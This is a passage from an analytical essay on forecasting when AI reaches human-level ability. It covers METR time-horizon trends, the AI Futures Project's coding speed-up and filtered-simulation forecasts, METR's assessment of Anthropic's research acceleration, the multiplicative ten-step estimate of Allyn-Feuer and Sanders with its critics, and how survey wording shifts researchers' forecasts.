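These doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error wouldn't affect the doubling time, because it would change every horizon by the same factor.

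Long tasks are the hardest to measure. METR's January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed just five of them under timed conditions. METR estimated how long the rest would take people. In May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) warned that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. It also added tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse. For example, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none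 of the designs useful.

### Which horizon, and how fast it grows

Nobody knows which horizon would amount to human-level ability, even in programming. The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and shows when the 50% horizon would reach various lengths.

| Threshold | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
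| One working year (2,000 hours) | December 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Three working years | May 2028 | February 2029 | April 2031 |
| A hundred working years | August 2029 | October 2030 | April 2034 |

The table assumes exponential growth, but some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. They argue that going from a one-year project to a two-year project requires fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The horizon would pass a hundred years in August 2028 instead of October 2030, and would pass every finite threshold by June 2029.

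We can't tell from past data whether the trend is exponential or faster. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. More recently, Epoch AI compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's time horizon. The acceleration seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so it could be a one-time increase in the growth rate rather than a continuing one.

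The short doubling time since 2024 may also come partly from measuring task difficulty by how long tasks take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops METR's assumption that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while above 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between early 2023 and late 2024, so some of their progress in that period was easier than the increase in task length suggests.

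### The coding speed-up model

The AI Futures Project first used METR's time horizon to forecast when an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff, would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they came to prefer another measure for two reasons. They were not sure that any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder, and people disagreed so strongly about faster-than-exponential growth that the same data gave very different dates.

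The measure they preferred was the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at the leading companies. A speed-up of 1x means no help at all, so the simple version of their model extrapolates the excess over 1. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2x, an excess that doubles every five months, and a threshold of 20x for the automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

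log₂(19/1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

At five months each, these take about 21 months and end in May 2028.

The threshold matters less here than it does with time horizons. The full model's median threshold is 32x, and using that instead of 20x delays the date only to September 2028. The present speed-up matters more, and the evidence about it conflicts. In a METR trial that required developers to do some of their work without AI, they were 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast when they used it. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4x.

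| Speed-up in August 2026 | Excess doubles every 5 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x (low end of METR's trial) | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2x (high end) | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff survey) | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The trial's figures are almost certainly too low for August 2026. METR (2026) published them in February and warned that a growing number of developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably gained the most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure the working time of people who ran several AI agents at once.

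The survey's 4x figure is probably too high. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal 4x would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post considers this very unlikely. People also have trouble answering complicated questions about quantities accurately, as METR (2026) noted when it surveyed 349 workers about their own gains from AI.

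A biased survey can still show how fast the speed-up is growing. The speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. If the staff had always reported three times the true excess, the doubling time would be the same. Kokotajlo's group lengthened this estimate to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

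### Revisions in both directions

These forecasters revise their dates often. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for that event was 2027 when work on the scenario began in the summer of 2024, but had moved to 2028 by the time it was published. He kept the scenario in 2027 because he still considered that the single most likely year.

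In the group's December 2025 model, AI gives researchers less help before it can fully automate coding, so full automation comes about three years later than in their previous model. The group has since moved its estimates earlier three times. The table gives medians for the automated coder, except in its last row.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
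| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model with less early help from AI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding speed-up and revenue added as measures |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April revision. METR's new set of tasks and newly tested models both showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which by itself shortens any wait by more than a quarter. Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that shortens the wait by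 another six months. Only the first change comes directly from the trend, since the second is a new judgement about the horizon required.

In August, the three methods (time horizons, coding speed-ups and the revenue of the leading AI company) all gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason for more confidence. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group admits that its members may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland made his forecast later than the model's because he expected the model to have mistakes he couldn't identify. He gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070, while Kokotajlo gave the same chances by January 2027 and April 2030.

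### METR's study of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, its staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main public evidence, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single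 score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's faster progress. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

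Doubling the rate of overall progress would require researchers to get much more than twice as much done. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more in three steps, the first of which is to work out how much faster software progress would have to be. Effective compute grows through both hardware and software, and AI is mostly speeding up the software. If hardware multiplies effective compute by five each year and software by ten, as in Ho's estimate, software progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall growth rate without extra hardware. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

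Second, researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labour. If software progress is proportional to the square root of each, making it two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra ends up with a speed-up of roughly ten for researchers, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

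This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the square depends on how much experiments matter to software progress. If progress depended mainly on labour, a three- or fourfold speed-up could be enough. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used different data to find a lower bound on how much AI was raising researchers' productivity. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the quality and wordiness of the code hadn't changed, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone were making researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagreed.

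### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts and estimated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's two numbers if the 80% applies to the logarithm of the acceleration, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Their *AI 2027* scenario doesn't reach this speedup until five months later.

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, their own model had given less than a 4% chance in August that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November.

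They responded by filtering the model's simulations. The model draws random values for its uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments, and simulates a future for each set of values. The group kept only the futures in which the speed-up in November 2026 was about 1.7. This applies Bayes's rule by counting. If 1,000 simulated futures include 30 that fit, the new forecast comes from those 30. Among the futures that fitted, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, only three months away.

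They then added a second condition, that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May 2026, and the forecast moved later. Although 1.2 is also a sign that AI was already helping, having two observations shows how fast AI is progressing as well as how far it has come. Most simulated futures that reached 1.7 in November had grown very rapidly from a lower level in May, so a speed-up of 1.2 in May implied slower growth.

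Suppose the excess of AI's speedup over 1 grows exponentially. If it rose from 0.1 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubled every 2.1 months, and progress would be ten times as fast as without AI about eight months later, in July 2027. If it rose from 0.2 to 0.7, it doubled every 3.3 months, and progress would reach that speed about twelve months later, in November 2027.

The group also tried several simpler methods:

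| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, using only the November speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to work on) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that AI gives per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in self-reported speed-ups | Mid-2028 |

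From this, each of them concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it sooner than the others, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Paul Christiano also announced shorter timelines that month. Most of the five methods depend on data from one company over about a year, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence.

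Filtering is less reliable when the observation is so unlikely. The surviving futures come from the edge of the model's range, where several inputs have extreme values at once, and nobody chose those inputs with such cases in mind. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults that might explain the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, the futures that happen to match 1.7 may be wrong about what comes next.

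Filtering on exactly 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose a forecaster's prior for the November speed-up is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1.25, with a 4% chance of at least 1.7. Suppose METR's evidence points to 1.7 but could easily be off by 30% in either direction. Combining the two gives a best estimate of about 1.4. The forecaster should adopt 1.7 only if the old model deserves no trust, or if METR had much stronger evidence than it could publish.

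### The withheld evidence

METR says it had such evidence. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely and describe what was missing. But outsiders can't check the reasons for the 80% figure, which is the basis for treating the company's speedup as evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

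Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, so it had a motive to appear to be moving fast. But its public statements had been more cautious than its data, so it probably wasn't trying to exaggerate. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

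The published evidence also allows weaker conclusions. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had already suggested that the jump at Mythos Preview might be temporary, because Anthropic may have moved to a larger class of model. It had also suggested that the company might tune its models to its internal benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by the old pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend.

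### Benchmarks and useful work

A more damaging objection is that all these trends describe tasks with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the horizon inferred from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in real work and 41 times as long as the one Google found.

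Astra's figures fit this pattern. Its 12-hour horizon in September is no longer than the one METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February. If horizons had doubled every four months since then, Astra's would have been about 40 hours. Either growth has slowed or, more probably, the two numbers come from different kinds of work.

If horizons on real work always lag benchmark horizons by a factor of 33, the lag delays a forecast by only about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If real-work horizons double every eight months instead of every four, the remaining doublings take twice as long and the gap keeps widening. Five months of data from one company is too little to show whether the lag is constant or growing, though this kind of data is more useful than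 another benchmark.

METR's own findings support part of the objection. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did. METR also compares its two-hour tasks to work a new employee could do in two hours, which someone who knows the project may finish much faster. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress in choosing research directions may well be slower than progress in coding.

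Defenders of the November forecasts can answer that METR based its estimate of a doubled pace on the results of a real company's research. If AI helped only with tidy exercises, it couldn't have made the company's models improve faster. This is a good reply to the claim that benchmark gains are useless, but a weaker one to the claim that they exaggerate progress, because METR also used benchmarks to measure the models' improvement.

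### Should forecasters have seen it coming?

Mowshowitz thinks the revisions were in the right direction but late. He suggests that people should have expected METR's findings, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months. About six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 already included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz had made his large revisions earlier and made only small ones in November.

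His complaint follows from the rule that expected changes to a forecast must cancel out. Anyone who thought METR would probably confirm the companies' story should have raised their forecast before the report appeared, and then changed it only modestly in November.

The AI Futures Project was right to change its forecast a lot after outsiders who saw the data confirmed a result it had given less than a 4% chance. AI companies benefit from sounding close to a breakthrough, so outside confirmation is real evidence. The earlier estimate is harder to defend. It was a reasonable output from the model in August, but anyone who read the Opus 5.5 documentation in September should have raised it well before November.

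Mowshowitz also worries that some people have now gone too far and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Forecasts of exponential growth are sensitive to small errors in the rate, so a modest correction to METR's estimate could move these dates by a year or more.

### From automated research to human-level AI

A superhuman AI researcher could do all of an AI company's research, but it might not be able to run a school or repair a boiler. It would matter to a forecast of human-level AI mainly because it could build systems that can do those things. Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding. But experiments still take computing power and time, and a system trained on checkable problems might improve quickly at those and slowly at everything else.

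AI may not be very far behind in other kinds of intellectual work. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in a field is a thousand times shorter than in software, it needs ten doublings to reach software's current level. That takes a little over three years at four months per doubling and almost six years at seven.

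Whether AI automates its own research in 2027 or 2032 makes little difference to a twenty-year probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has an 85% chance of doing so by 2036. They give AGI, as the LEAP panel defines it, a 90% chance by December 2046 if that happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The total is 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 30% = 81%. HLMI also requires robots that can do every physical job more cheaply than people, so the same forecaster might lower the 90% and 30% to 70% and 15%, which gives 62%. Both totals assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

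Nearly every extrapolated date in this section is before 2035. Taken literally, the trends would make human-level intellectual work by 2046 almost certain, so any serious doubt has to rest on reasons outside the trends. Growth could slow when companies can no longer multiply their computing power fivefold each year, or progress on tasks whose results are easy to check might not carry over to other tasks. In Lifland's August forecast, the date by which the probability reaches 90% is more than forty years after the median date, which leaves plenty of room for such failures.

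## Estimates from multiplying necessary steps

One way to doubt the trends is to list everything that has to go right before AI can do people's work. A forecaster gives each step a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiplies them. For three steps,

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*|*A*) × P(*C*|*A* and *B*)

The formula is always true, but the product shrinks quickly as steps are added. If each step has an 80% chance, four steps have a 41% chance of all succeeding, and ten have an 11% chance.

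### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes the most detailed case of this kind. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had earlier studied the physics of transistors. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance at roughly 10–45%.

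The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean $25 an hour or less, including the cost of any robot bodies, with the systems in large-scale use by the start of 2043. An AI as clever as a person but too expensive to replace one wouldn't count, though they thought that kind of AI was much more likely by then than one that met the definition.

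| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent suitable algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past the deadline | 70% | 0.7% |
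| AI itself doesn't cause or advise a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't delay it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't delay it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't delay it | 95% | 0.4% |

The lowest factor, running costs, depends on how much the brain computes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10²⁰–10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. Their figure is higher mainly because of research by Beniaguev and colleagues on how hard it is to imitate a single neuron. A machine that fast would have cost about $1 million an hour in 2023, so costs had to fall about 100,000-fold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chips to become only 10 to 100 times as cost-effective, so AGI would also have to use far less computation than a brain.

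They had little idea how much AGI would need, so they gave equal probability to ten ranges, from a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computation to a hundred thousand times as much. If chips improve tenfold, AGI is cheap enough only in the lowest range, and every further tenfold improvement adds another range. Weighted by how likely they thought each improvement was, this gives

0.5 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.06 × 30% + 0.02 × 40% ≈ 16%

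The 40% for learning speed reflects how long people take to master a job. An AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés one after another, improving its technique each time, can't do it faster than a human chef. If AGI arrived shortly before 2043 and needed thirty years of experience to become a chemist or lawyer, it wouldn't be ready until around 2073. The authors thought simulations or many copies practicing in parallel might speed this up, but probably not for every job in time.

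For chips and power, they considered seven equally likely requirements, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion. The chance of meeting the requirement fell from 98% for the smallest to under 1% for the largest, and averaged 46%. For war, they estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, most likely over Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline. Together these give a 30% chance that war causes such a delay, and so a 70% chance that it doesn't.

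### How far small changes move the answer

The next table adds the same number of percentage points to all ten factors, with a maximum of 100%.

| Change to every factor | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| 10 points lower | 0.03% |
| No change | 0.4% |
| 10 points higher | 2.3% |
| 20 points higher | 7.4% |
| 30 points higher | 20% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out how hard it is to reach even 10%, and the table supports this. But it also shows that a modest bias could greatly change the result. If each of their factors were ten percentage points too low, each would still look reasonable, but their overall estimate would be nearly six times too low.

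The answer changes even more if the steps share a common cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI becomes good enough to speed up all kinds of research. In that case, running costs have a 60% chance of falling far enough, and the other four technical steps have a 90% chance each. To keep every step's overall probability at the authors' figure, the chances without such AI must be lower, from 53% for algorithms down to 5% for running costs. The chance that all five technical steps succeed is then

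0.2 × 39% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 8%

instead of 1.1%, and the final answer rises from 0.4% to 3%. If the five steps always succeed or fail together, only the least likely one matters, and the answer is 6%. The authors suggest this shortcut to readers who think some steps are closely linked, but they believe their own factors already take such links into account.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky made the best-known criticism of this kind of argument in 2016, when he called its misuse the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the estimate from prediction markets was 74%. A candidate who passes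 four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so Silver should have given the later stages higher chances. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that a low initial estimate may still have been reasonable, because Trump's success surprised many people.

Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake even when they know the rule, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one does. They also leave out other ways to reach the same result, and they avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps should each get a probability of 99%, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 90% gets only about 35%.

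Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk 2016), he wanted more examples before calling the method a fallacy, since businesses use it successfully to predict how many potential customers will buy something. But businesses can measure what share of people pass each stage, and no one has comparable data on how often cheap robots follow once AGI algorithms exist.

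Errors can also make estimates too high. Van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people often fail to multiply the chances of independent events. In everyday life, success at one stage usually makes the next more likely, so the habit may come from situations where it works. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how listing many alternative routes can make anything look likely. If ten independent routes each have a 3% chance, at least one succeeds 26% of the time, but someone who rounds each up to 10% gets 65%.

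Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this criticism and discuss Silver's mistake themselves. They say their steps are general enough to cover most routes to AGI, and that they estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they assume that a world on course for AGI builds chip factories much faster but is also more likely to go to war. As a check, they applied the same steps to the year 2100 and got 41%. This shows that the method can produce a high estimate when its users think each step is easy, but not that their probabilities for 2043 are right.

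### Objections and replies

Sanders debated the paper at length with readers online, and the most important objection was that success in one area can make up for failure in another. Suppose we add five independent random quantities, each with an even chance of being above its average. The sum also has an even chance of being above its average, but someone who requires all five to be above average would put the chance at 1 in 32. Similarly, very efficient algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed, and a very capable AI could make do with worse robots.

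Sanders replied that conditional probabilities account for this, but they do so only if failure at any step rules out the final result. The paper allows for some trade-offs within a step, since its 16% covers software and hardware efficiency together. It allows for fewer between steps, and the critics were right that this lowers the estimate.

Another reader noticed that five of the ten steps are about things going wrong, while no step covers unexpected help. The reader proposed three events that could put AGI back on course: an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive AI, or an investment boom. With a 5% chance each, at least one happens 14% of the time. By the authors' own figures, the technical steps succeed 1% of the time and nothing derails them 38% of the time, so the total becomes

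0.01 × 38% + 0.99 × 14% ≈ 14%

That is more than thirty times the original estimate. With a 1% chance for each event, the total is still about 3%. Sanders agreed that the paper hadn't given these possibilities their own probability, and said that doing so would be "very reasonable". But the reader's 5% is no better supported than the paper's figures, and an investment boom might not be enough to bring AGI forward by decades.

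Sanders also conceded that if chip production has grown enormously, as the fifth step requires, much of it is probably outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage. He thought their 70% might rely too much on where factories were in 2023.

Self-driving cars came up repeatedly because the paper uses their slow progress as evidence of missing algorithms and slow learning. A critic questioned this because, by the paper's own estimate, the cars also had far too little computing power. They ran on about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but the estimate implies that driving needs at least 10¹⁸ if it takes even 1% of the brain. Any one of these problems would be enough to explain the delay, so the paper shouldn't use the same evidence to lower several factors. Sanders called this an "excellent argument", but was reluctant to change his estimate much because the cars still coped badly with unfamiliar places.

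Sanders and his main critic eventually agreed that their biggest disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development. Sanders argued that automating half the work at a 400-person laboratory would be like having 800 people, which would be helpful but not revolutionary. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest this is too cautious for software, but they provide much less evidence about factories and robots.

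### The steps in December 2026

**Algorithms.** The 60% estimate now looks too low, given what GPT-6 Astra can do, although reliability and long-term memory are still weak. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes Demis Hassabis saying in June 2026 that AGI was "only a few years out now". By AGI he means purely cognitive abilities, so his forecast is relevant to this step and the next, but not to robots or chip factories.

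**Learning speed.** Companies train models on many attempts in parallel, and a model learns in months from text that would take a person decades to read. This works well for programming and mathematics, but less well for jobs like teaching children to swim (Sanders's example), where practice is slow and mistakes are serious.

**Running costs.** If chips keep becoming about 1.5 times as cost-effective each year and algorithms three times as efficient, the cost of a given ability will fall 100,000-fold in under eight years. The paper gave a fall of that size a 16% chance within twenty years. Its starting point may also have been wrong. Using Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, and changing nothing else in the calculation, raises the 16% to about 70%.

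**Robots.** Few robots do general work yet, so there is little reason to raise the 60%.

**Chips and power.** The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. After adjusting for the increase in computing power per dollar, spending on them must be growing by roughly 68% a year. The paper gave only a 10% chance that wafer production would grow by 58% a year for fifteen years. Spending isn't the same as wafer production, and a few years of growth may not continue for fifteen, but production has started well ahead of the paper's forecast.

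No war has stopped Taiwan's chip factories, and no government has halted the training of larger models. As the paper predicted, though, governments have more reason to intervene as AI becomes more powerful.

A forecaster who accepts all this might raise the five technical factors to 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 75%. Sixteen of the original twenty years remain, so the risks from war, pandemics and depressions should fall by about a fifth. With the other two factors unchanged, the estimate is about 10%, or about 25% if the technical steps succeed or fail together.

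### A median near 2030

In 2022, a writer known as porby gave a very different estimate in the essay *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, putting the median year for AGI at about 2030. Porby wrote the essay for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a charitable fund, and revised it in May 2023 for the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered.

porby's main argument was that AI had achieved a surprising amount with very simple methods. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it can't even divide arbitrarily large numbers in a single step. Yet GPT-3 could write working code and fairly consistent stories. porby concluded that much of what we call intelligence is easier to compute than people had assumed, and that letting models work through problems in several steps would take them much further.

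The essay also argued that progress didn't depend on the transformer, and that if one line of research stalled, several others could replace it. Researchers were still finding large improvements by following hunches they couldn't explain, which suggested that many easy discoveries remained. Spending was also rising quickly, with Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue up 25-fold in six years.

These observations were good reasons to expect fast progress, and later models have mostly supported them. But porby did not calculate a date from them, and they would fit a median of 2038 almost as well as 2030. The argument about many lines of research would also be weaker if those lines all share the same limitation, as Byrnes's supporters suspect.

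Part of the gap between the two forecasts comes from their definitions. porby's AGI only has to be capable enough to threaten humanity's future if people misuse it or it has the wrong goals. It doesn't need cheap robots, a wage of $25 an hour, or enough chips to do a large share of the world's work. Without those three steps, the remaining factors in the 0.4% forecast multiply to 9%.

Most of the gap comes from how many things each forecaster requires to succeed separately. Even changing the paper's estimate of the brain's computing power, the largest factual dispute, raises its answer only to about 1.8%. If we keep all ten of the paper's factors, but let the technical steps succeed or fail together and include the three helpful events at 5% each, the answer is 18% for the same demanding kind of AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat each obstacle as able to prevent AGI on its own, while porby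 expects researchers to get around most obstacles and thinks that progress on one will help with the others.

The authors come close to acknowledging this in an appendix, where they list twenty futures without transformative AGI and two with it. Weighting each future equally gives a starting estimate of 9%. They admit that someone who listed two failures and twenty successes could start at 91%.

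## Why forecasters give such different numbers

Allyn-Feuer, Sanders and porby disagree about how the obstacles to AGI fit together. Forecasters who agree about the technology can also give very different numbers if they are asked different questions or their answers are averaged differently. In the AI Impacts surveys, each researcher received a randomly chosen version of a question, which lets us measure the effect of wording.

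### Four versions of one question

In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within ten, twenty, and forty or fifty years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years based on the first group's answers, and within 34 years based on the second group's. It gives both versions equal weight, which produces the published date of 2047.

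A reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, includes the answers as the researchers gave them, before anyone fitted a curve. They show how much the twenty-year probability depends on the question:

| Event | What respondents had to name | Median twenty-year probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | A year | 50% |
| HLMI | A probability | 30% |
| FAOL | A year | Under 10% |
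| FAOL | A probability | 2% |

The researchers who named a year for HLMI gave a median of twenty years for the 50% point, which is a twenty-year probability of 50%. Their median for the 10% point for FAOL was forty years, so their twenty-year probability of FAOL must be below 10%.

Researchers give earlier forecasts when asked to name a year than when asked for the probability by a given year, even for single occupations. When asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, researchers gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked instead for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Nobody knows which form of question gives more accurate answers.

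The 69-year gap between the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL is even larger, and harder to explain. Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating FAOL, respondents also had to consider four particular occupations and name another that machines would be among the last to take over, which may have made them think harder about the difficulties. Respondents most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners), perhaps because people notice the difficulties most easily in work like their own.

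Some respondents may also have thought that FAOL required companies to adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review for RAND, where they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

### Averaging people who disagree

Where AI Impacts averaged the researchers' probability curves, Adamczewski took the median, and he also merged HLMI and FAOL into one estimate.

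| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
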